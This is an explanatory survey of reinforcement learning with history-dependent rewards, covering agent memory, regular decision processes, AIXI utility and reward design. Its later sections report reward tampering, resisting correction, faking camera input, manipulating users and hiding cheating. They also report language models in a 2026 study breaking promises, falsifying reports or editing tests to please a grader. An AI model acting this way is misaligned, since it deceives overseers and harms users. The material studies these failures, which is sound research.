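A small gradient doesn't guarantee a good policy. Suppose the coffee robot sets its bit at random, ignores it, and almost never makes coffee. If there is an open order on 3 visits in 10, the gradient is close to zero. Changing what the robot writes has no effect while it ignores the bit, and making more coffee without regard to orders reduces its reward by 1 per cup on average. Yet the robot earns about 0 per visit when it could earn 1.8. Kar and colleagues leave open when the method finds the best policy. In their experiments, they added a penalty that keeps all the policy's probabilities away from zero, so the agent continues to explore.

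### Training memory for reward or for prediction

They tested ASMPG in five simulated environments:

| Environment | What the agent observes | What it has to infer from its history | Possible agent states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | one of 7 patterns, in a maze with 11 positions | which of several identical-looking places it is in | 8 |
| Hallway | the walls next to it | its position | 8 |
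| Medical treatment | the patient's current health | toxicity and drug resistance from earlier treatments | 3 |
| Machine repair | whether the machine is healthy or degraded | accumulated wear | 8 |
| Cart-pole | velocities only | the cart's position and the pole's angle | 4 |

In the treatment task, aggressive treatment helps most at first, but it makes later treatments less effective and causes side effects that accumulate. An agent that observes only the patient's current health can't tell when to use a milder treatment.

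The researchers compared ASMPG with two versions of an earlier method that trains its memory by prediction. Each method trained on a million steps of experience in each environment, with 10 random seeds. ASMPG performed better in all five environments. Its results fluctuated more during training, especially in the mazes, because totals from individual episodes give noisy gradient estimates.

The other methods ran with their standard settings, while ASMPG's network size varied between environments, so some of its advantage may come from tuning. Each of these environments also has a hidden state with the Markov property, so the experiments don't test environments without such a state, which the theorem also covers.

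ASMPG still assumes that the agent receives a reward after every step. If it received only one score per episode, it could use that score in place of every $R_{t:H}$, and the gradient would still be right on average, though noisier. But if the owner is out and some rewards are missing, the agent can't compute the sum without a way to fill them in.

### Regular decision processes

An NMDP can depend on its history in any way at all, which leaves little for a learner to rely on. A regular decision process assumes that a finite automaton keeps track of everything relevant in the history. It has three main parts:

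- a finite set of automaton states, one of which is the starting state
- a transition function $\delta(q, a, o)$, which gives the next automaton state after action $a$ and observation $o$ in state $q$
- a distribution $e(q, a)$ over the next observation, with the reward counted as part of the observation

For example, if a coffee machine jams on every third use, an automaton with three states is enough to model the jams. The agent can't see the automaton's state, but if it knew the automaton, it could work out the state with certainty from the history. It could then use that state as its memory and treat the problem as an MDP.

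In practice, the agent has to learn the automaton, often from records of someone else's behaviour. In *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, Murjani and Patel (2026) ask when such records can distinguish two candidate models. They describe a freight planner who avoids a route for one period after every late delivery on it. The two models differ on whether lateness carries over into the next period. The records contain no trip on the route just after a late delivery, so they fit both models equally well, however many other trips and late deliveries they include. A single trip just after a late delivery would provide evidence.

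Their smallest worked example is a T-shaped maze in which the agent sees "left" or "right" at every step. It can wait, or it can run to the end of the corridor. In the cue model, running shows the agent's first observation again, and waiting shows left or right at random. In the blind model, every observation is random. The two models assign these probabilities to some two-step histories:

| History | Cue model | Blind model |
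|---|---|---|
| Wait and see left, wait and see right | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Wait and see left, run and see left | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Wait and see left, run and see right | 0 | 1/4 |

If the recorded agent always waited, both models give every history of length $T$ the same probability, $(1/2)^T$. A person who starts out thinking the models are equally likely will still think so after a million steps. Yet the agent has visited every state of the cue model's automaton, because each episode is equally likely to enter the state for "left" or the state for "right". Visiting every state is therefore not enough to identify the model. If the agent had run once and seen its first observation again, the odds in favour of the cue model would have doubled. A different observation would have ruled that model out.

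### Finding the missing experiment

Checking every history of length $T$ would take exponential time. Murjani and Patel avoid this by running the two candidate automata side by side:

1. Start both automata in their starting states.
2. For each action that the recorded policy might take, compare the two models' probabilities for the next observation.
3. If they differ, stop. The records can distinguish the models, given enough data.
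4. If they agree, follow every possible observation to the next pair of automaton states, and repeat the comparison for any pair not yet checked.
5. If no unchecked pairs remain, no amount of data from this policy can distinguish the models.

The method works because two models that have agreed at every step so far assign the same probability to the history. The first difference between them must therefore come from a single step at a pair of states the policy can reach. Each pair needs checking only once, so the running time is proportional to $|Q||Q'||A||O|$, where $|Q|$ and $|Q'|$ are the sizes of the two automata. For the T-maze, this product is $3 \times 1 \times 2 \times 2 = 12$, while there are about a trillion histories of 20 steps.

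The same search can find an experiment that would tell the models apart. If the agent is allowed to run, the search stops at the second step, where running always gives "left" in one model but only half the time in the other. The method's results matched a brute-force check on all 3,700 pairs of models that Murjani and Patel tried, and it checked a million pairs of states in less than five seconds.

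The test needs two fully specified candidates, so it can't show that a third model is wrong. In its basic form, it also requires that the policy can take the same set of actions after any history. If the probabilities are estimated from data, they will almost never match exactly, so the user has to decide how large a difference to ignore.

Murjani and Patel used the method to examine an assumption behind RegORL, the first algorithm with a proof that it can learn regular decision processes efficiently from fixed data. RegORL's guarantee requires that any two automaton states the policy can reach at the same step lead to sufficiently different futures. A number $\mu_0$ measures the smallest such difference, and the amount of data needed grows as $1/\mu_0$. The assumption failed in three of four environments:

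| Environment | What depends on history | Recorded policy | $\mu_0$ | $\mu_0$ after adding the missing action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-maze | running repeats the first observation | always waits | 0 | 1/2 |
| Rotating levers | the payout probabilities rotate after each reward | always pulls the first lever | 0 | 1/4 |
| Cheat levers | a certain sequence of pulls unlocks the best payout | never pulls the third lever | 0 | 1/24 |
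| Rotating maze | the directions rotate every three moves | always stays put | no states to compare | 9/256 |

In the rotating maze, the assumption holds only because the policy reaches a single automaton state at each step, so there is no pair of states to compare. The maze's records are still not enough to tell the two candidate models apart. Every recorded policy in the table leaves out an action that would have been informative, so these results don't show how often the assumption fails for real datasets.

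In environments this small, random actions would have filled the gap as well as a designed experiment. Design becomes important when the missing experiment is a long sequence of actions. In one corridor, the agent had to take eight particular actions in a row. After 25 episodes, the average evidence for the true model, measured as the base-10 logarithm of the odds, was 15.05 with the designed experiment and 0.39 with random actions. An agent that always picks the next action it expects to be most informative can also miss such a sequence, because the first action alone often provides no information.

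### Q-learning on a summary of the history

Many practical agents apply Q-learning to an agent state as if it had the Markov property. Some of the classical theory survives this. Convergence, described earlier for processes with stable long-run frequencies, also requires the agent to keep trying every action in every agent state. The limit is the unique solution of

$$Q(s,a) = \bar r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \bar P(s' \mid s,a) \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

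Here $\bar r$ and $\bar P$ are the reward and transition probabilities averaged over all histories that share the summary $s$. If the summary is non-Markovian, these averages can depend on how the agent behaves while it learns, whereas in an MDP they do not.

The room-only coffee robot shows how much this can matter. Suppose again that ignored orders stay open and that a new one arrives with probability 0.3 if none is pending. While it learns, the robot makes coffee at random on a fixed share of its visits:

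| Share of visits with coffee during learning | Visits with an open order | Average reward per cup | Policy it learns | What that policy earns per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 68% | +2.8 | always make coffee | −1 |
| 80% | 35% | −0.5 | never make coffee | 0 |

In the first row, the robot earned about 0.56 per visit while it was learning, and then switched to a policy that loses 1. In an MDP, Q-learning converges to a policy at least as good as the one that collected the data, but that guarantee doesn't hold here.

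An MDP always has a best policy that never changes over time. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2024) shows that this can also fail when the agent doesn't observe the full state. In its example, an agent moves along a row of cells, some of which look the same but need different actions. In each cell, one action earns 1 and moves the agent forward, and the other loses 1 and sends it back to the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that uses its history can earn 10, while the best fixed, non-random rule based on the current observation earns 4.02.

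The agent does better if it cycles through several rules. The best cycle of three earns 7.48 and the best cycle of nine earns 9.61. A longer cycle isn't always better, since the best cycle of four earns only 6.18. Cycling through rules amounts to adding a small clock to the agent state, which helps here because the time step helps indicate where the agent is. Sinha and colleagues prove that Q-learning with a separate table for each position in the cycle also converges.

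Many agents also use regularised Q-learning, which typically rewards them for keeping their actions somewhat random. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2025) prove in *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* that this version also converges. The policy it learns is random, which can be an advantage, since the room-only robot does best by making coffee at random on about a quarter of its visits. But the researchers can't guarantee that the agent finds the best policy for its summary, and the policy it learns still depends on how it explored.

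### How good the summary has to be

The learned values are accurate if the summary predicts well. In *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments*, Chandak and colleagues assume that, after every possible history, the summary's prediction of the next observation differs from the full history's by at most $\varepsilon$. This means that the two never disagree by more than $\varepsilon$ about the probability of any event. With rewards between 0 and 1, the learned values are then within

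$$\frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

of the best values for an agent that uses its full history. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 allows an error of 1 on a scale from 0 to 10. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the same $\varepsilon$ allows an error of 100 on a scale from 0 to 100, so the bound is useless.

In *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments*, Kara and Yüksel object that requiring a good prediction after every history is too strict for POMDPs, because a short window of recent observations may work well on average and still fail after a few unlucky sequences. They show that Q-learning on such a window comes close to the best policy if the influence of old information fades quickly enough. This condition would not hold for a coffee robot whose owner orders in the morning and expects the cup at five.

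Accurate prediction isn't always necessary. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) includes examples in which Q-learning finds the optimal values even though the agent state isn't Markovian. The relevant condition, according to the paper, is that all histories with the same summary must have the same optimal value for each action, though they may still lead to different observations.

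In large problems, agents need to approximate values as well as summarize history. *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (Kara, 2026) studies agents that estimate values as a weighted sum of features. Estimating the value of a fixed policy still converges under suitable conditions, including that the influence of the past fades fast enough. Q-learning converges only in special cases, such as when the features divide the possible states into separate cells. This limitation also exists in ordinary MDPs, so history dependence isn't the cause.

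Velicheti, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Adaptive Agent Design*, separate two reasons why a policy from regularised Q-learning can fall short. One is the deliberate randomness, which lowers the policy's value by at most $\tau \log|A|/(1-\gamma)$, where $\tau$ sets how random the actions are. With four actions, $\tau = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, this bound is about 0.14, and the designer can reduce it by lowering $\tau$. The other is the information missing from the summary, which more Q-learning can't restore.

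Velicheti and colleagues therefore search over memory updates as well. For each candidate, their algorithm runs Q-learning on the same recorded data, tries the resulting policy in the real environment, and uses the total reward to choose the next candidate. They prove that, in POMDPs, one version of the search approaches a point where small changes to the memory no longer help. Another version eventually finds the best mixture of a given set of memory updates. Although the Q-learning can reuse recorded data, testing each new candidate requires new episodes with rewards.

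## What an agent aims at when it computes its own reward

An agent that summarises its history well can handle an environment that depends on that history, but the methods for finding such a summary still take their rewards from the environment. If the agent computes the reward itself, the designer has to choose the inputs, which could be the latest camera image, the whole history or the agent's beliefs about the world. This choice matters more as agents get better at planning, because they may find ways to get high reward that the designer never intended.

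### AIXI and its reward channel

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a theoretical model of an agent with unlimited computing power. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. Both can depend on the whole history. AIXI chooses its actions as follows:

1. It considers every environment that a program of a very general kind can describe. Each hypothesis $\nu$ gets a starting weight of $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of its shortest description. A 10-bit hypothesis therefore starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one.
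2. After each percept, it uses Bayes' rule to shift weight towards the hypotheses that predicted the percept best.
3. It follows the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards under the weighted mixture.

No computer can run AIXI exactly. It still has the textbook's external reward, which arrives with every percept. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace this reward with a utility function $u$ that scores whole histories, so percepts need to contain only observations. The agent then maximises

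$$V^\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[u(\text{history})\right]$$

For the coffee robot, $u$ could count the cups the robot delivered to people who had ordered them, giving less weight to later cups. An earlier proposal, the knowledge-seeking agent, scores a history by how much the observations surprised the agent.

Some utility functions have no best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step $t$ is worth $1 - 1/t$. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that never presses the button gets nothing. Wyeth and Hutter therefore require $u$ to be continuous, which means that events far enough in the future can change the utility only slightly, and they show that a best policy then exists.

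### Hypotheses that stop predicting

Some programs in AIXI's mixture make predictions for a while and then run forever without making another. No algorithm can identify all of these programs, so AIXI has to include them. The probabilities it assigns to the possible next percepts can therefore add up to less than 1. For a history $x$, the missing probability is

$$L_\nu(x) = \nu(x) - \sum_{a} \nu(xa)$$

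where $xa$ is the history with one more step $a$. If $x$ has a probability of 0.8 and its only two continuations have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, then 0.1 is missing.

AIXI's usual formula adds up the rewards that a hypothesis predicts and leaves out the missing probability. A utility function can only score complete histories, so the designer has to decide what the missing probability means.

Many researchers treat the missing probability as a chance of death, in which case the history ends and $u$ must also assign values to finite histories. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that it could equally represent ignorance, in which case the history continues but the hypothesis does not specify how. Such a hypothesis corresponds to a set of probability distributions, each of which allocates the missing probability differently. They evaluate a policy with the Choquet integral, which here equals the lowest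 expected utility under any distribution in the set.

For example, a hypothesis might give the coffee robot a 50% chance of a history worth 10 and a 30% chance of one worth 4, with no prediction for the other 20%. The robot's history so far is worth 3.

- If the missing 20% means death, the expected utility is $0.5 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 3 = 6.8$.
- If it means ignorance, and spills could reduce the total to −5, the expected utility is $0.5 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 4 + 0.2 \times (-5) = 5.2$.

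If nothing could reduce the total below 3, both calculations would give 6.8. Wyeth and Hutter prove more generally that the Choquet integral equals AIXI's standard value when rewards are never negative and can be zero.

In other cases, the two interpretations can favour different actions. In one of the paper's examples, action 1 gives a reward of 1, and action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the agent receives it. Successive rewards have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

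| Policy | Value if missing probability means death | Value if it means ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Always take action 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always take action 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

The lowest reward in this environment is 1, so even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step. Worst-case reasoning makes the agent bolder because death isn't one of the cases it considers. The death interpretation would also cause a problem if every reward were negative, because an agent could avoid further losses by dying.

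Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death. Another advantage of the ignorance interpretation is mathematical. If a program can approximate the utility function and the hypotheses from below, it can also approximate the resulting values from below, which isn't generally possible under the death interpretation. But they concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. Another option is to rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, which would give the coffee robot an expected utility of 6.2/0.8 = 7.75.

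### Tampering with the reward function

An agent that maximises the reward it receives may have a reason to interfere with whatever produces that reward. In a 1954 experiment, rats that could stimulate their brains' pleasure centres by pressing a button became addicted and forgot to eat. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) studies when an agent has such a reason and how to remove it.

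In their example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area in a small grid. Its reward is

$$R_t = \theta_{\text{diamond}} \times \text{diamonds in the area} + \theta_{\text{rock}} \times \text{rocks in the area}$$

The user wants only diamonds, so the reward settings should be +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but they start reversed. Visiting the user corrects them. The agent can also flip either setting by stepping on a special tile. A standard agent will set both to +1 and collect everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the area, it receives a reward of 3, while the intended reward is −1.

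One remedy is for the agent to score every possible future with the reward function it has now. At step $k$, it maximises $\sum_t R(S_t; \theta_k)$ instead of $\sum_t R(S_t; \theta_t)$. A coffee robot with this design wouldn't rewrite its reward function to give 10 for standing still. After the rewrite it would stand still and serve no coffee, and its current function gives that future a low score.

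But an agent with this design may also resist corrections. The result depends on how it plans:

| Design | What the agent does in the grid |
|---|---|
| Maximises the rewards it will receive | sets both parameters to +1 |
| Uses its current function and expects changes to it to affect its later actions | leaves the tiles alone but avoids the user |
| Uses its current function and plans as if that function will never change | leaves the tiles alone and doesn't avoid the user |
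| Tries to learn what the user intends | visits the user as soon as possible, if it trusts the correction |

Everitt and colleagues derive these incentives from diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. However capable an agent is, it can have a reason to influence something for the sake of reward only if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to its reward.

These conclusions depend on assumptions about the environment, including that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read the function, an agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate. A practical drawback of the third design is that the agent ignores possible future changes to its reward function, so it may do something now that makes a later, corrected goal impossible to achieve.

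### False observations and Hibbard's remedy

An agent can still tamper with the inputs to a protected reward function. If the coffee robot scores each camera image by whether it shows a full cup on the desk, taping a photograph of that scene over the lens gets the same score as serving coffee. A utility function over the whole sequence of images can have the same weakness, because the robot can fake the entire sequence.

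In principle, a history-based reward can prevent this because the history also includes the agent's actions. Everitt and colleagues show that if an agent can reliably do the task by following some fixed rule for choosing actions from the history, there is a reward function that rewards it only for following that rule. In one of their grids, this function would reward the agent for moving up, moving right and stopping. But a designer who knows the right actions could program them directly, so this doesn't help much in practice.

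In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed a more useful approach with two steps. The agent first infers a model of the world from its history, and its utility function then scores the state of the world according to that model. In Everitt and colleagues' version, the reward is a function of the agent's belief state $B_t$, its summary of what it has learned:

$$R_t = R(B_t)$$

This can remove the benefit of the photograph. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 10% chance of a cup on the desk. An honest camera shows a cup 95% of the time when one is there and 5% of the time when it isn't. Seeing a cup then raises the probability to

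$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.95}{0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.9 \times 0.05} \approx 68\%$$

With the photograph over the lens, the camera shows a cup whether or not one is there. For a robot that remembers taping up the photograph, the chance of seeing a cup is therefore 1 in both cases, instead of 0.95 when a cup is there and 0.05 when it isn't. Seeing a cup is then no evidence that one is there, so the robot's probability stays at 10% and it gains nothing from the photograph.

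The remedy works only if the reward function decodes the agent's beliefs correctly. In a neural network, these may be thousands of numbers with no obvious meaning, and the agent may find a combination that the reward function scores as success when the agent hasn't succeeded. Further training can also change what the numbers mean. An agent that foresees such a change may try to prevent its own model from improving, unless it plans as if the model will stay the same. The agent's beliefs also contain no more information than its history, so this reward, like any other function of the history, can't depend on events the agent never finds out about.

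### Honest pictures can still mislead

A reward for each observation can fail even if the agent never tampers with anything. Even a wise and well-informed person who could rate every image from a robot's camera could not give a completely black image a rating that is always right, because it might mean that the lights are off and everyone is asleep, or that the robot is shut in a cupboard while the house burns down.

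The sequence of events causes a similar problem. If the reward depends only on the current image and there is no discounting, a delivery followed by an order gets the same total reward as an order followed by a delivery.

If a designer chooses ratings to produce good behaviour rather than to describe how good each image is, the right ratings will depend on the environment. For example, a reward for blue pixels might lead a robot to look for blue objects in one house and to stare at a blue screen forever in another.

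This argument is strongest for agents that plan far ahead and see only a small part of the world. In finite, deterministic environments where the agent observes the full state, some Markovian reward always makes the desired behaviour optimal. Scoring whole trajectories also avoids much of the problem, because the evaluator can consider the order of events and how they relate.

### Goals that have to be learned

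Researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, doubt that anyone could write a suitable utility function for a complex goal. Even a simple-sounding goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, is hard to specify. If the function scores what the agent sees, the agent gets the most utility by staring at paperclips, and loses some whenever it looks away to make more. If it scores the agent's internal model, the designer has to know beforehand how a far more advanced system will represent a paperclip. The researchers acknowledge they can't prove the task is impossible.

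They conclude that such agents will have to learn their utility functions from examples. They criticise the textbook convention of including the reward in the environment, since experiences in the real world don't come with rewards attached. People could correct a learned function later with more data, but a planner that looks for the highest score tends to choose plans that the function overrates. Suppose that 1,000 plans are equally good and that their scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the plan with the highest score will be overrated by about 3.2 points on average.

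An agent that acts while still learning its goal may also influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. The banker goal is easier to satisfy and is worth 10, while the doctor goal is worth 1.

| What the child expects | Effect of choosing which parent to ask | Type of learning process |
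|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on which career | none | uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | can change the answer, but the odds stay at 50% | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | decides the career | riggable |

In the last case, the child can choose the easier goal by asking the mother. Suppose that asking her lowers the child's reward by 2, from 10 to 8 as a banker or from 1 to −1 as a doctor. The child still asks her, because 8 as a banker is more than 1 as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that agents with riggable learning processes can make such choices, which reduce their reward under every goal they are considering.

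Keeping the odds fixed doesn't prevent all manipulation. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as White or Black, and the agent is supposed to learn that its goal is to win. Before the toss, it can swap the two possible goals, White's victory and Black's victory. Each is still the goal half the time, but the agent is now rewarded for losing, which is much easier.

An uninfluenceable process rules this out by making the goal depend only on facts about the environment, $\mu$. The agent's history $h$ then provides evidence about those facts but doesn't change the goal:

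$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

One way to build such a process is to have the agent estimate what it would have learned if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent may still have a reason to seek information by unwelcome means, such as forcefully interrogating the user. When the agent tries to learn the user's intentions directly, the designer also has to specify how the user's words and actions relate to those intentions. The agent can't learn this relationship from data, because it never observes the intended reward.

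### Can feedback correct a measured reward?

Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* also proposes a learned reward, which combines real-world measurements and is adjusted in response to user feedback. Critics object that feedback only helps the system choose among combinations of measurements, and that a sufficiently capable agent could exploit all of them. If the reward depends on heart rate and steps walked, for instance, the agent could get a high score by forcing the user to exercise. It could also manipulate or threaten the user into reporting satisfaction. Developers can fix such problems as they appear in today's systems, but a more capable agent might expect the correction and hide its behaviour.

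One reply is that developers have a strong incentive to solve the problem, since an agent that cheats is less useful. The feedback that teaches a model to get the right answer could also teach it not to lie. This is plausible for cheating that developers can detect, but it doesn't address agents that conceal their cheating.

Another reply is that training an agent with a reward doesn't necessarily make reward its goal. Many people avoid addictive drugs even though they expect to enjoy them, because they judge taking them by the values they already have. An agent might likewise come to value its user's fitness and have no interest in falsifying the fitness measurements. Or it might come to value something else that happened to accompany high rewards in training. What trained agents aim at is therefore partly an empirical question.

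### Testing whether a model tries to please its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), a team from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied this question in language models. During reinforcement learning, a grader, usually an automated program, scores the model's outputs. As long as the grader rewards the behaviour the developers intended, a model that tries to get a high score behaves identically to one that tries to do what the developers intended. The researchers therefore gave models false beliefs that put the two aims in conflict.

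They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. For one copy, the documents said that the grader rewarded one coding style and that users preferred another. For the other copy, they swapped the two preferences. The documents described only what the grader and users wanted, so the models had no examples of AI behaviour to imitate. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. If $p_1$ is how often the first copy uses the style its grader supposedly rewards, and $p_2$ is how often the second copy uses that same style, the measure is

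$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

A positive value means that the grader's supposed preference has more influence than the users'. The two preferences had to conflict because a model that learns only the grader's preference may assume that users share it. The researchers described the preferences in training documents because a capable model might disbelieve a preference stated in the prompt or recognise it as a test.

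To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right target, except that the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model's existing preference for the grader.

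They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence grew during training. Changes were much smaller in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

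In another test, about honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | $\Delta$ |
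|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version broke the promise about as often before it saw any documents as it did after seeing documents that said the grader rewarded finishing. The main effect therefore came from the documents that said the grader rewarded honesty, which made it much more honest. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model could succeed only by falsifying reports.

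Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks where they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On short Python tasks, beliefs about the grader shifted one model's choice of coding style by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 without this training, and the other model's by 15 points, compared with 2.

These results are good evidence that the late o3 version's behaviour depended on what it thought the grader rewarded. They don't show whether it valued the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The comparison over time comes from one training run, and most of the tasks were short. Since the tested versions of o3 had no safety training, the results don't show how the released model would behave.

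No model computed its own reward in the experiments, so the results can't show whether doing so would reduce the problem. A model that did could learn to satisfy its own evaluator in the same way, including any mistakes the evaluator makes.
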